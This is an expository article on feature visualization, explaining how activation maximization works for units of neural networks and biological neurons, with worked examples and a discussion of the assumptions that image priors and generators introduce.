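# Explaining units of black-box neural networks without assumptions about the function they compute

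## What it means to explain a unit while assuming nothing about it

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar parts called units, which are arranged in layers. An image classifier, for example, takes in an image as a list of numbers, passes it through the layers and returns a score for each category. A unit may be a single neuron, which multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, sums the results, adds a constant and replaces any negative total with zero. It may also be a convolutional channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the image. Training adjusts the weights until the network as a whole makes few mistakes. What a unit in the middle of the network responds to is a by-product of this process rather than an engineer's choice, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out.

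Several methods attempt this one unit at a time, and feature visualization is the best known. A computer searches for an image that excites the unit strongly, and a person infers from it what the unit detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call the images that make a cell fire its preferred stimuli. They later used the same technique to find cells that responded to faces, and to one actress, Halle Berry.

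The mathematical description of a unit is short. Let an image consist of $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1. CaffeNet, the classifier behind most of the illustrations in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, takes colour images 227 pixels square, so $d$ is 227 × 227 × 3, or 154,587. The set of all possible images is then a cube with $d$ dimensions, and a unit is a function

$$f : [0,1]^d \to [0,1].$$

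The number $f(x)$ is the unit's activation on the image $x$. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, with activations scaled between 0 and 1. A convolutional channel returns a grid of numbers, one for each position, so for a channel $f$ must be a summary of the grid, such as its mean. The function has a value at every point of the cube, although nearly all of those points are images that look like television static and photographs occupy a minute part of it.

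### Two senses of "black box"

"Black box" ordinarily means something opaque. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) use the phrase this way in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* when they complain that people usually apply deep networks with no information about what led to a prediction. But opacity can mean a lack of access or a lack of assumptions, and the two are easy to confuse.

Take access first. Some systems accept inputs and return outputs while their internal workings stay out of reach: the observer cannot read the weights, and cannot compute the gradient, which is the list of numbers stating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A neuron in a living brain is like this. Nguyen and colleagues describe two teams of neuroscientists who synthesized images to excite neurons in macaque monkeys. An experimenter can show the monkey a picture and record the firing,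 but a brain comes with no file of weights. (Some of the resulting images resembled other monkeys and the human nurses whom the animal often met.)

An analyst can have full access to a unit and still assume nothing about the function it computes. Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, is an image classifier from Google whose trained weights anyone can download. An analyst can inspect every weight that feeds a unit halfway through the network and can easily compute the unit's gradient, but nobody can say in advance whether the unit's function is smooth or jagged, or whether it has one peak or fifty. An analyst who assumes no such property is treating the unit as a black box in the no-assumption sense. For the purposes of the analysis, $f$ could be any function from the cube to the interval between 0 and 1. This is what Geirhos and colleagues mean by general black-box functions.

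Feature visualization usually requires access to a network's internals but no assumptions about the function it computes. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers who study a finished network often assume access to its parameters and architecture, because the simplest form of the search follows the gradient. Conversely, a user may only be able to query a remote system but know that it computes an affine function, that is, a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs plus a constant. Then $d + 1$ well-chosen queries recover the function completely, so knowing what kind of function a system computes can be more useful than seeing inside it.

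Even when a network's weights are open, the function $f$ that a unit computes can be unknown to someone interpreting a feature visualization. The weights determine $f$ entirely, and anyone can learn $f(x)$ for a given image by running the network, but the interpreter reasons from one or a few pictures and their background beliefs about the unit, rather than from millions of weights. "Assuming nothing" means having no such background beliefs, and the question is how much the interpreter can then justifiably conclude from the pictures.

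### Explaining a unit and explaining one output

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, *Distill*, 2017) divides research on interpreting networks into feature visualization and attribution. An attribution method takes a function $f$ and one image $x$, and returns a score for each of the $d$ numbers in the image to show which parts were responsible for the network's response. These scores explain that one response and may look quite different for another image. Feature visualization takes only $f$ and returns an image that is supposed to characterize the unit in general.

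The terminology is not settled. In *FICNN*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) reserve "interpretation" for the study of what a network represents internally and "explanation" for the justification of its predictions. Olah and colleagues note that some earlier authors used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

In practice the two often work together. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a post announcing a research article of the same title, gives the example of a photograph of a dog. Feature visualization identifies one of the active units as a detector of floppy ears, and attribution then shows how the floppy ear raises the probability that the network assigns to "Labrador retriever". The second step leans on the first. If the unit is in fact responding to something else, the attribution may still measure its contribution correctly, but it will be the contribution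 of a thing with the wrong name. (Attribution also faces impossibility theorems of its own.)

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), which sets out to explain "any black box function", distinguishes what a function does from how its internal mechanism does it. Feature visualization addresses what a unit does. It may use the network's wiring to find an image, but the image does not show that wiring.

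### Two works from 2019 and the missing assumption

Geirhos and colleagues cited two 2019 publications as examples of the black-box view, but neither proposes a new way to explain a unit.

*Demystifying the Black Box* (Heinrich, Zschech and colleagues, 2019), an information systems conference paper, describes a trade-off in which deep networks have become accurate at tasks such as image recognition and time series prediction, but their users can no longer tell why the networks return the results they do. The paper proposes a scheme for classifying methods that interpret and visualize these results. According to the abstract, it also characterizes those methods, reviews the state of the art, and discusses limitations and further research.

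The survey by Nguyen and colleagues has a narrower subject, the search for an input that activates a unit as strongly as possible, which they call activation maximization. They review the existing techniques, interpret the search in terms of probability, and discuss its uses in debugging and explaining networks. Researchers have applied the technique to output units and hidden units, to pairs of units, to networks that classify video or write captions, and to biological neurons. In one demonstration, Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on images with scrambled colour channels, as a programming error might produce. The visualizations came out in the same false colours, so they would have revealed an error that might well not have shown in the accuracy figures. The survey concludes that these techniques "enable us to shine light into the black-box neural networks", though it also lists open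 problems, including the lack of rigorous ways to evaluate the visualizations.

Geirhos and colleagues came to both works because they wanted to prove theorems about when feature visualization is reliable, and they had to specify which functions the theorems covered. They looked for such a specification in the literature, which they reported "does not place assumptions on the function". The function could belong to any unit in a "black-box" network, and they cite both works at the word "black-box".

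Heinrich and colleagues write in their abstract about a lack of transparency, and Nguyen and colleagues use a metaphor about light. Both use "black box" in its ordinary sense, and neither claims that a unit might compute anything whatever, so their wording is weak evidence for that view. Nguyen and colleagues' definition of activation maximization does support it, however. The definition covers the activation of any unit, or any other neural response a researcher wishes to study, and places no condition on how that response depends on the image. The constraints they discuss keep the image recognizable and do not restrict $f$.

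The oldest source, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), is a partial exception. It introduced activation maximization, which Erhan and colleagues wanted to work on as large a class of models as possible. To their surprise, the search kept arriving at roughly the same pattern from different random starting images, which suggested that the units they tested each had a single peak. Their confidence that the pattern characterizes the unit rests partly on this finding. So they did hold a belief about the shape of $f$, based on experiments with networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images.

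It is not safe to assume that a unit in a larger network has only one peak. Olah and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars. Even if a unit has only one peak, we still do not know whether its activation falls steeply or gently around that peak, and so how many other images excite the unit nearly as much.

### What researchers expected to learn

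Erhan and colleagues made the earliest claim, that the pattern which excites a unit most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". This claim is modest because a first-order representation is an approximation, which can leave out part of what the unit does.

Later statements went further. Olah and colleagues argued that optimization can reveal "what a model is really looking for", because it separates the things that cause a unit to respond from things that merely accompany the causes. This is a good reason to prefer it to collecting photographs that excite the unit. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the picture alone whether the bird or the branch caused the response, but an image generated from scratch might contain only the part that did. The same group wrote in their 2018 research article that "Feature visualization helps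 us answer what the network detects", a sentence that Geirhos and colleagues quote. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), an announcement for a general audience, made the boldest claim, that the method could display what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects.

Geirhos and colleagues also quote the 2017 *Distill* article's caution that feature visualization alone will never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and that researchers should combine it with other tools. Most users of feature visualization rely on the weaker claim that it informs them about what a unit detects, which can be true even if the method falls well short of complete understanding.

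### Prediction on new inputs

If we say that a unit detects dog fur, we are predicting how it will respond to images it has not yet been shown. A new photograph of a spaniel should activate it, and a photograph of a teapot should not. Geirhos and colleagues use this idea to test whether a visualization gives a person some understanding of $f$. If it does, the person should be able to use it to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

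They consider three levels of success. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and its true activation on a new photograph is 0.8. Under the strictest standard, a viewer must predict exactly 0.8. Under a looser one, the prediction must fall within a fixed margin of error, say between 0.7 and 0.9. Under the weakest, the viewer only has to say whether the activation is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum, so "above one half" would be correct here. A viewer who cannot do this can hardly claim to know what the unit detects.

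The people who developed the method had been applying this test informally all along. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose visualization contained a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that it responds to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images for the same unit, forcing them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, one had edges curving upward, and the common element seemed to be the texture of fur. Real images from the dataset broadly confirmed this revised guess. They included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit, a response that a guess based only on the first visualization would not have predicted.

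Nguyen and colleagues report a case in which visualizing a whole network's output led to a correct prediction about its behavior. They synthesized images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained trees and branches with no birds. This suggested that the network would report a bird wherever it found a branch. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the caption still mentioned one. Similarly, videos synthesized for a network that classifies human activities looked like unrelated frames in no particular order, and shuffling the frames of real videos left the network's top answers much the same.

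In each of these cases, the visualization suggested a hypothesis, which researchers then tested on real images. This is a respectable use of visualizations, but it does not establish how far a viewer can trust an untested hypothesis. Leavitt and Morcos, in a passage of *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that Geirhos and colleagues quote, warned that these visualizations encourage viewers to assume that a visualization is representative of the neuron's behaviour.

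One can reasonably object that prediction over the whole cube is too strict a standard, since nobody cares what a unit does with static. This objection affects which evidence counts. A guarantee has to hold for every function that the viewer's assumptions allow, so whether one exists is a mathematical question, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that none exists when the viewer assumes nothing. On ordinary photographs, a viewer might predict most units well without any guarantee, but only experiments can show whether this happens. In both settings, the test is whether a person who has seen a unit's visualization can predict its activation on a new image better than a person who has not.

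## Searching for the input that excites a unit most

Hubel and Wiesel found their edge-detecting cell by accident. In 1958 they were showing a cat circular spots of light and dark while listening to its cortical neurons over a loudspeaker, and the neurons stayed silent. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, after several hours on one cell they inserted a slide with a black dot into their ophthalmoscope and, as Hubel put it, "the cell went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the slide's edge, not the dot.

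Experimenters who choose images by hand can find only the best of the images they try, and there are far too many to try them all. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, calculate that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels allows about $10^{24082}$ different greyscale images. The alternative is to use each response to choose the next image. This is easy with an artificial network, because a computer can work out how every pixel affects the unit.

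### Climbing the gradient

Erhan and colleagues came to activation maximization through the drawbacks of using real images. Someone who collects the pictures that excite a unit most has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common. But the search need not stay inside a dataset. If we hold the network's weights fixed, the activation depends only on the image, and we can look for the image that makes it as large as possible:

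$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on the image $x$, the same function as $f(x)$ above. "Arg max" means the image that maximizes the activation, not the maximum activation itself. The search also needs a limit on $x$, since otherwise it could often raise the activation forever by making the image more intense. Erhan and colleagues treated $x$ as a vector and fixed its length (norm). Another option is to keep each pixel between 0 and 1.

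The usual method of search is gradient ascent. The computer starts from some image $x_0$, calculates the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the step size. Training a network uses nearly the same calculation but changes the weights instead of the images.

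The user has to choose a starting image, a step size and a rule for stopping. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the images in the dataset, and ended the search when the activation had almost stopped rising. They found by trial that one step size worked for all the units in a layer. They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. Other users stop after a fixed number of steps or once the activation passes a threshold.

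None of this depends on the kind of network that contains the unit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) credits Erhan and colleagues with the method and notes that Le and colleagues later applied it to a deep autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on units in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The networks had between 4 million and 86 million weights. For the output unit "ladybug", all four searches produced red and black spots, although the transformer's were more diffuse.

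### A search with two pixels

Suppose a unit receives an image of only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2).$$

Brightness in the first pixel excites this unit and brightness in the second inhibits it. Its activation runs from 0 to 2, and dividing by two would put it on the scale used earlier without moving the peak. Wherever the unit is active, the gradient is $(2, -1)$, so with a step size of 0.1 each update adds 0.2 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The search starts from a uniform grey.

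| Update | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The third update would take the first pixel to 1.1, so the computer caps it at 1, and from then on only the second pixel changes. The search ends at the true maximum, $(1, 0)$, a white pixel beside a black one.

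The image the search finds depends on the limits we set as well as on the unit. If we fixed the image's length at 1 instead of bounding its pixels, the search would find roughly $(0.89, -0.45)$ for the same unit, which includes a negative brightness. Erhan and colleagues tried limiting pixels to between 0 and 1 for handwritten digits, but this gave worse results, so they allowed values that no real image could have.

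Gradient ascent needs a nonzero gradient, and even this unit doesn't have one everywhere. At $(0.2, 0.8)$ the weighted sum is $-0.4$, so the unit returns 0 and still returns 0 after any small change to the input. The gradient is therefore zero, and the search never moves. A quarter of all possible starting points have this problem. One solution is to maximize the weighted sum before the unit cuts off negative values. The search from $(0.2, 0.8)$ then reaches $(1, 0)$ in eight updates. Erhan and colleagues likewise worked with the total input to a unit rather than its final output.

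A badly chosen step size can also make the search fail. For example, suppose a unit's input is a single pixel $x$ and its activation is $1 - 4(x - 0.5)^2$, which peaks at $x = 0.5$. If the search starts at 0.3 with a step size of 0.25, it alternates between 0.7 and 0.3, and the activation stays at 0.84. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves to 0.46 and the search converges to the peak.

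Even a well-tuned search is not guaranteed to find the highest activation. Suppose a two-pixel unit returns the larger of $2x_1 - x_2$ and $3x_2 - 3x_1$. From $(0.5, 0.5)$ the search climbs to $(1, 0)$ as before and stops with an activation of 2, because every small allowed change from there lowers the activation. From $(0.2, 0.8)$ it climbs to $(0, 1)$, where the activation is 3. Someone who ran only the first search would have no sign of the higher peak.

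Running the search from several starting images helps, but it can't prove that the result is the maximum. Erhan and colleagues were surprised that different starts led to the same result, but when they enlarged their patches of natural images from 12 pixels square to 20, the search no longer converged on a single optimum. They suspected that it had converged before because the smaller images were simple. Agreement between starts can also be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often end in similar places, even though some units respond to quite different things, such as a CaffeNet unit that responds to the faces of both people and lions. Anyone can run the search without assuming anything about $f$, but calling its result the maximum requires knowing something about the shape of $f$, for example that it has no other peak.

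### Why the result looks like noise

On a real image classifier, an unconstrained search usually produces an image that looks like television static. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. Starting from a random image, the search found one that strongly activated the unit. The network classified this image as a bell pepper, but a person can't recognize anything in it.

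Simple arithmetic explains much of this. CaffeNet takes 154,587 numbers as input. Suppose that near the starting image, the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to each number is either 0.001 or -0.001. If we shift every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, a change too small to notice, the activation rises by about 1.5. The shifts follow the signs of the gradient, so they look like static if those signs vary irregularly from pixel to pixel. Thousands of imperceptible changes can therefore add up to the same activation as a pepper would produce, without making the image look anything like a pepper.

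The gradient varies so sharply from pixel to pixel partly because convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers, by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. *Feature Visualization* shows that these operations leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the noise forms. Photographs consist mostly of gradual changes in brightness, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out, so a search that follows such a gradient moves away from images that look like photographs.

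A search that starts from a photograph can go wrong in a related way. Nguyen and colleagues cite a picture of a school bus that a network labelled "ostrich" after slight changes to the image. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

The static is a good answer by the definition of $x^*$, because the unit does respond strongly to it. But it doesn't help a person who wants to know which photographs will excite the unit. Researchers therefore add regularizers that penalize noisy images, or search only among images that a generator network can produce. Both methods introduce assumptions about what images should look like.

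### Exciting one unit more than its neighbours

An image that maximizes one unit may excite another even more. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image synthesized for a network's "hartebeest" output is likely to also strongly activate its output for "impala", another African antelope. The objective involves only one unit, so nothing in it prevents this. The image may show what antelopes have in common and omit whatever distinguishes a hartebeest.

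Erhan and colleagues had checked for this in 2009 by feeding each unit's optimal pattern to all the other units they were studying. Most patterns activated mainly their own unit. But their networks were trained on digits and small image patches, which didn't include categories as similar as two kinds of antelope.

One remedy is to maximize the unit's share of the activation in its layer. The softmax function, which classifiers use to convert their final scores into probabilities, calculates such a share:

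$$s_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

In a layer with just the two antelope units, one image might give hartebeest an activation of 10 and impala 12, and another might give hartebeest 8 and impala 3. A search for hartebeest's highest raw activation picks the first image. But hartebeest's softmax value is only 0.12 for the first image and 0.99 for the second, so a search on the softmax picks the second, which is more distinctive.

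Unfortunately, the softmax also rises when the activations of other classes fall. A third image that gives the hartebeest unit an activation of 2 and the impala unit $-8$ has a softmax value of 0.99995, the highest of the three, although it barely excites the hartebeest unit. Zhu and Cangelosi maximized raw scores for this reason, and Olah and colleagues also found that raw scores gave better-looking images.

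Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the poor images came from the difficulty of the search rather than from the inclusion of other units. The gradient of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x} = s_i\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}\right).$$

In a network with 1,000 categories, $s_i$ may be around 0.001 at a random starting image, and this factor shrinks the whole gradient a thousandfold. Maximizing the logarithm of the softmax removes the factor and leaves the part in brackets, which raises the chosen unit and lowers its strongest competitors. Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well in practice. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent adjustment and found that it seemed no better than maximizing the softmax itself. The two groups used different constraints on their images, which may explain why their results differ.

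The softmax makes $s_i$ depend on every unit in the layer, so an image that maximizes $s_i$ shows what distinguishes the unit from the others. That image could mislead someone who wants to predict $a_i$ on a new photograph.

### Search when no gradient is available

So far we have assumed that a computer can calculate the gradient. For a black box whose internals we can't access, the obvious alternative is to estimate it by changing one input at a time and measuring the response. This would be slow with a living neuron. A 256-by-256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers, so estimating a single gradient would take 196,609 images. Ponce and colleagues showed their monkeys each image for a tenth of a second, followed by a blank screen for one or two tenths. At that rate, one step of gradient ascent would take about 11 to 16 hours.

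To make the search feasible, Ponce and colleagues searched over codes of 4,096 numbers, which a generator network turned into images, instead of searching over pixels. They also replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm, which requires only a score for each image. An experiment began with 40 codes for random grey textures. The researchers showed the images to a macaque and scored each code by how much the neuron fired. The algorithm kept the ten best codes unchanged and produced 30 new ones by mixing and mutating codes, favouring those that had scored well. The researchers repeated this for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 images, which took one to three hours depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the screen.

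Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. Firing in response to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 experiments. The responses to the best evolved image and the best natural image shown in the same experiment differed significantly in 25 cases, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. The researchers do not claim to have found the global maximum, and they doubt that a neuron must have a single best image. Repeated searches on the same neuron produced images that shared some features and differed in others.

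They also tested whether a neuron's evolved image predicts its response to other images. For neurons in three monkeys, they showed the monkey natural photographs that were very similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to the neuron's evolved image. The neurons fired most for the most similar photographs and less for the others. This is evidence of prediction on new images, but they measured similarity with the internal activations of AlexNet, an image classifier. The prediction therefore depends on both the evolved image and an assumption about which images are alike.

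In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the same kind of search on units of artificial networks, where they could compare its results with more than 1.4 million photographs. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, the best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs produced an activation of 30.67, and the best of the whole collection produced 40.55. A search that used 10,000 synthetic images reached 72.42. The search generally did as well in other networks, with exceptions in some early layers.

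Noise also makes the search harder, because a neuron's response to the same image varies between presentations. Xiao and Kreiman simulated this noise and compared three search algorithms. Estimating the gradient from small changes worked well on the deepest units without noise, but often failed with it, because random variation hid the effect of a small change. The genetic algorithm was less affected. Even with a high level of simulated noise, it found images that excited about half the units outside the deepest layer more than any photograph in the collection did.

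The same experiments show that the search can stop short of the maximum. When Xiao and Kreiman started from the 20 photographs that excited a unit most, instead of from random codes, the final activation in the middle and late layers was somewhat higher, so the random starts had missed better images. They also averaged the codes of pairs of images optimized from different starts. In the late layers, the resulting image excited the unit less than either original. This suggests that these units have either separate peaks or a single curved region of strongly exciting images.

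### Searching a model of the neurons instead

Other neuroscientists get a gradient by using an artificial network as a substitute for the neuron. They record the neuron's responses to a set of images, train the network to predict them, and run gradient ascent on the network's input to synthesize new images. They then show these images to the same animals to test whether the real neurons respond as predicted. Walker and colleagues did this in 2019 for the visual cortex of mice, and Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did it the same year for macaques.

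This method uses image presentations quite differently from direct search. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, which uses the method of Walker and colleagues, began with 5,100 photographs. The researchers recorded thousands of neurons at once, so the same photographs served for all of them, whereas Ponce and colleagues used up to 10,000 images in a single search. For the macaque data, *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes 640 images, each shown 31 to 51 times to average out the noise, for a total of at least 19,840 presentations. Once the model exists, however, a computer can query it any number of times.

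This freedom also allows searches in people to cover more images than a volunteer could view in a scanner. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* describes a search that starts by running 100,000 generated images through a model of the human visual system to choose the most promising categories.

A search on a fitted model may exploit the model's errors. Researchers fit the model to ordinary photographs, but gradient ascent leads to images that are nothing like them, where the model's predictions may be wrong. The synthesized image therefore describes only the model until someone shows it to the real neuron. Xiao and Kreiman name avoiding this problem as the advantage of searching on the neuron directly, and Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images could excite neurons more than images optimized through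 a fitted model.

### Feature visualization on a model of the whole cortex

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (May 2026) applied gradient ascent to a much larger model of this kind. TRIBE v2, from Meta, predicts functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through blood oxygen, at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. It makes these predictions from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Researchers normally judge such models by how accurately they predict new scans. Bladon and Bent wanted to know whether this one had also learned what each region of the visual cortex responds to.

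They chose seven regions whose preferences neuroscientists already know, and ran the search for 3,000 steps from each of five random starts. Maximizing the predicted activity of one region tended to excite many others too, so they subtracted the average activity of the rest of the cortex. They restricted the search to coarse greyscale images and penalized those with too much energy in their spectrum, but didn't use a generator.

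The images largely matched textbook descriptions of each area. Those for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, contained small oriented edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organized through V2, V3 and V4. Images for a face-selective region contained eyes, noses and jaws. Images for the middle temporal area, which responds to motion, showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the search could produce only still pictures. Images for a region that responds to places showed parallel straight lines, which Bladon and Bent chose not to interpret as buildings or landscapes.

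Two of the images had a higher predicted activation in a neighbouring region than in their target. The image for V3 reached 0.251 in V4 but 0.179 in V3, and the image for V2 reached 0.158 in V1 but 0.138 in V2. Bladon and Bent call the V3 image the only such case, but their table also includes the V2 image. Subtracting the average over the whole cortex evidently does not prevent this. The best image for the face region had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 of a real photograph of a face, though Bladon and Bent tried only one photograph.

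The study is good evidence that TRIBE v2 contains some recognizable functional anatomy. It does not yet show whether these images would excite a human brain, because Bladon and Bent did not scan anyone. They also interpreted the images themselves, knowing which region each came from, and did not ask anyone else to identify the faces or streaks.

All five of their restarts for the face region produced images with facial features, but the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The clearest face the method ever produced had a lower activation, and they substituted it by hand into their main figure. They recommend choosing a representative image by eye rather than by activation. This makes for better illustrations, but it lets the viewer's expectations influence the evidence. Someone who believes that a region detects faces will pick the best face, even when the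 model predicts a stronger response to something less face-like. Decades of neuroscience support that choice for the face region, but for a unit in the middle of an image classifier, we usually don't know independently what the picture ought to show.

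## Image priors and the assumptions they bring in

To keep the search from ending in static, researchers change what it looks for. Instead of the image with the highest activation, it looks for the best balance between activation and natural appearance:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr).$$

The regularizer $R(x)$ is the simplest kind of image prior, a constraint that keeps the search to images that look natural or readable. It does not depend on the unit, and it grows as the image becomes less natural by whatever measure the researcher has chosen.

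### Penalizing bright pixels

One early choice of $R$ was the sum of the squared pixel values, which stops the search from raising the activation by making pixels ever more intense. Its side effect is easy to see in the two-pixel unit from the previous section, which computes $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and peaks at $(1, 0)$. Suppose we subtract the penalty $\lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. Where the unit is active, the search now maximizes

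$$2x_1 - x_2 - \lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

Brightness in the second pixel only lowers this total, so $x_2 = 0$. For the first pixel, the derivative $2 - 2\lambda x_1$ is zero at $x_1 = 1/\lambda$, and the pixel cannot exceed 1.

| $\lambda$ | Best input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (0.25, 0) | 0.5 |

The white pixel fades to dark grey while the unit stays the same. Someone who saw only the last picture might think that the unit responds most strongly to dim light. They couldn't tell from the picture which $\lambda$ was used, and no property of the unit determines which $\lambda$ is right.

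Later researchers looked for penalties that distort the picture less. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) reports that Mahendran and Vedaldi got clearer images by using a penalty that raises pixel values to a power higher than two. A high power penalizes extreme values heavily and moderate ones very little. With sixth powers and $\lambda = 2$, the best input for our unit is about $(0.70, 0)$ instead of $(0.5, 0)$.

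Some priors are added specifically to change how the image looks. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes a search that includes a penalty on pixel values "to promote dark backgrounds". This may well make the images easier to read, but a viewer can't treat the dark background as evidence about the unit.

### Smoothing and shaking the image

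Pixel penalties control intensity but do little about static, because static can consist of moderate values. Total variation targets it directly, by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another option is to blur the image slightly at every step. If $r$ is the blurring operation, the update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

An edge is also a large difference between neighbouring pixels, so penalising such differences can remove it. Suppose we give the two-pixel unit the penalty $\mu\,|x_1 - x_2|$. At $\mu = 0.5$ the best input is still $(1, 0)$. At $\mu = 2$ that input scores $2 - 2 = 0$, whereas two white pixels score $1 - 0 = 1$, the highest possible score. The picture is then uniformly white, even though the second pixel inhibits the unit. Olah and colleagues describe the same problem in real images, where methods that suppress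 high frequencies discourage genuine edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but preserves their borders, helps a little.

Static also tends to depend on the exact position of every pixel, so researchers shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The search then maximizes the average activation over many versions of the image, so a pattern that works in only one position contributes little. Before each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, and then shifted it again. This method assumes that the unit responds to the same feature after such changes, which is plausible for a unit that detects dog faces but less so for one that responds to lines at one precise angle.

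Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune compared these methods on CaffeNet in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). They judged that results from total variation alone looked as good as those from total variation with random shifts. Blurring worked equally well when they combined it with shifts and reduced the blur as the search went on. Both methods left unnatural colours and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies.

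The fragments arise because the gradient both improves an existing ostrich and starts new ones elsewhere, since either change raises the activation. To discourage new ones, Nguyen and colleagues first smoothed the image heavily, which produced a single blurry object, and then sharpened the centre more than the edges. This reduced the number of fragments, but mostly because the procedure favours one central object, which is typical of ImageNet photographs.

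Settings that seem purely technical can also act as a prior. Olah and colleagues adjusted the strengths of wave patterns in the image instead of individual pixels, and rescaled the patterns so that fine detail changed more slowly. This doesn't move the peaks of the activation, but it can change which peak the search reaches. They could not tell whether it had this effect or only sped up the search. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts the whole approach to units inside image generators, where the search runs on a compressed code and needs regularizers designed for that code.

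### Searching through a generator

Smoothness is a local property, so an image can be smooth everywhere and still contain disconnected pepper parts. To get coherent objects, researchers used a second network trained to generate them. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes this method, deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM), in detail.

The generator $G$ takes a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers and returns an image. Its developers trained it to reverse part of CaffeNet: given the activations that a photograph produces in one of the later layers, it had to redraw the photograph. They also trained it against a network that tries to distinguish real images from generated ones, which pushes the output towards realism. To visualize a unit, the search keeps both networks fixed and adjusts only the code:

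$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(h_t)}{\partial h_t}.$$

Each step generates the image $G(h_t)$, measures the unit's activation on it, and follows the gradient back through the classifier and then the generator to the code. The regularizer now applies to the code and keeps it within the range the generator can handle. A small change to the code alters many pixels together, so the search can change the shape of a pepper without building it pixel by pixel.

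The images look much more like photographs, but the generator determines which pixels vary together. Suppose that in every photograph of our two-pixel world the second pixel is half as bright as the first. A generator trained on these photographs might produce only images of the form $G(h) = (h, h/2)$. The activation is then $2h - h/2 = 1.5h$, and the search returns $(1, 0.5)$. The grey pixel lowers the activation and appears because the generator can't produce a white pixel without it, but it looks like part of what the unit responds to.

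DGN-AM images also lack variety. Nguyen and colleagues note that they resemble the nine real photographs that excite the unit most.

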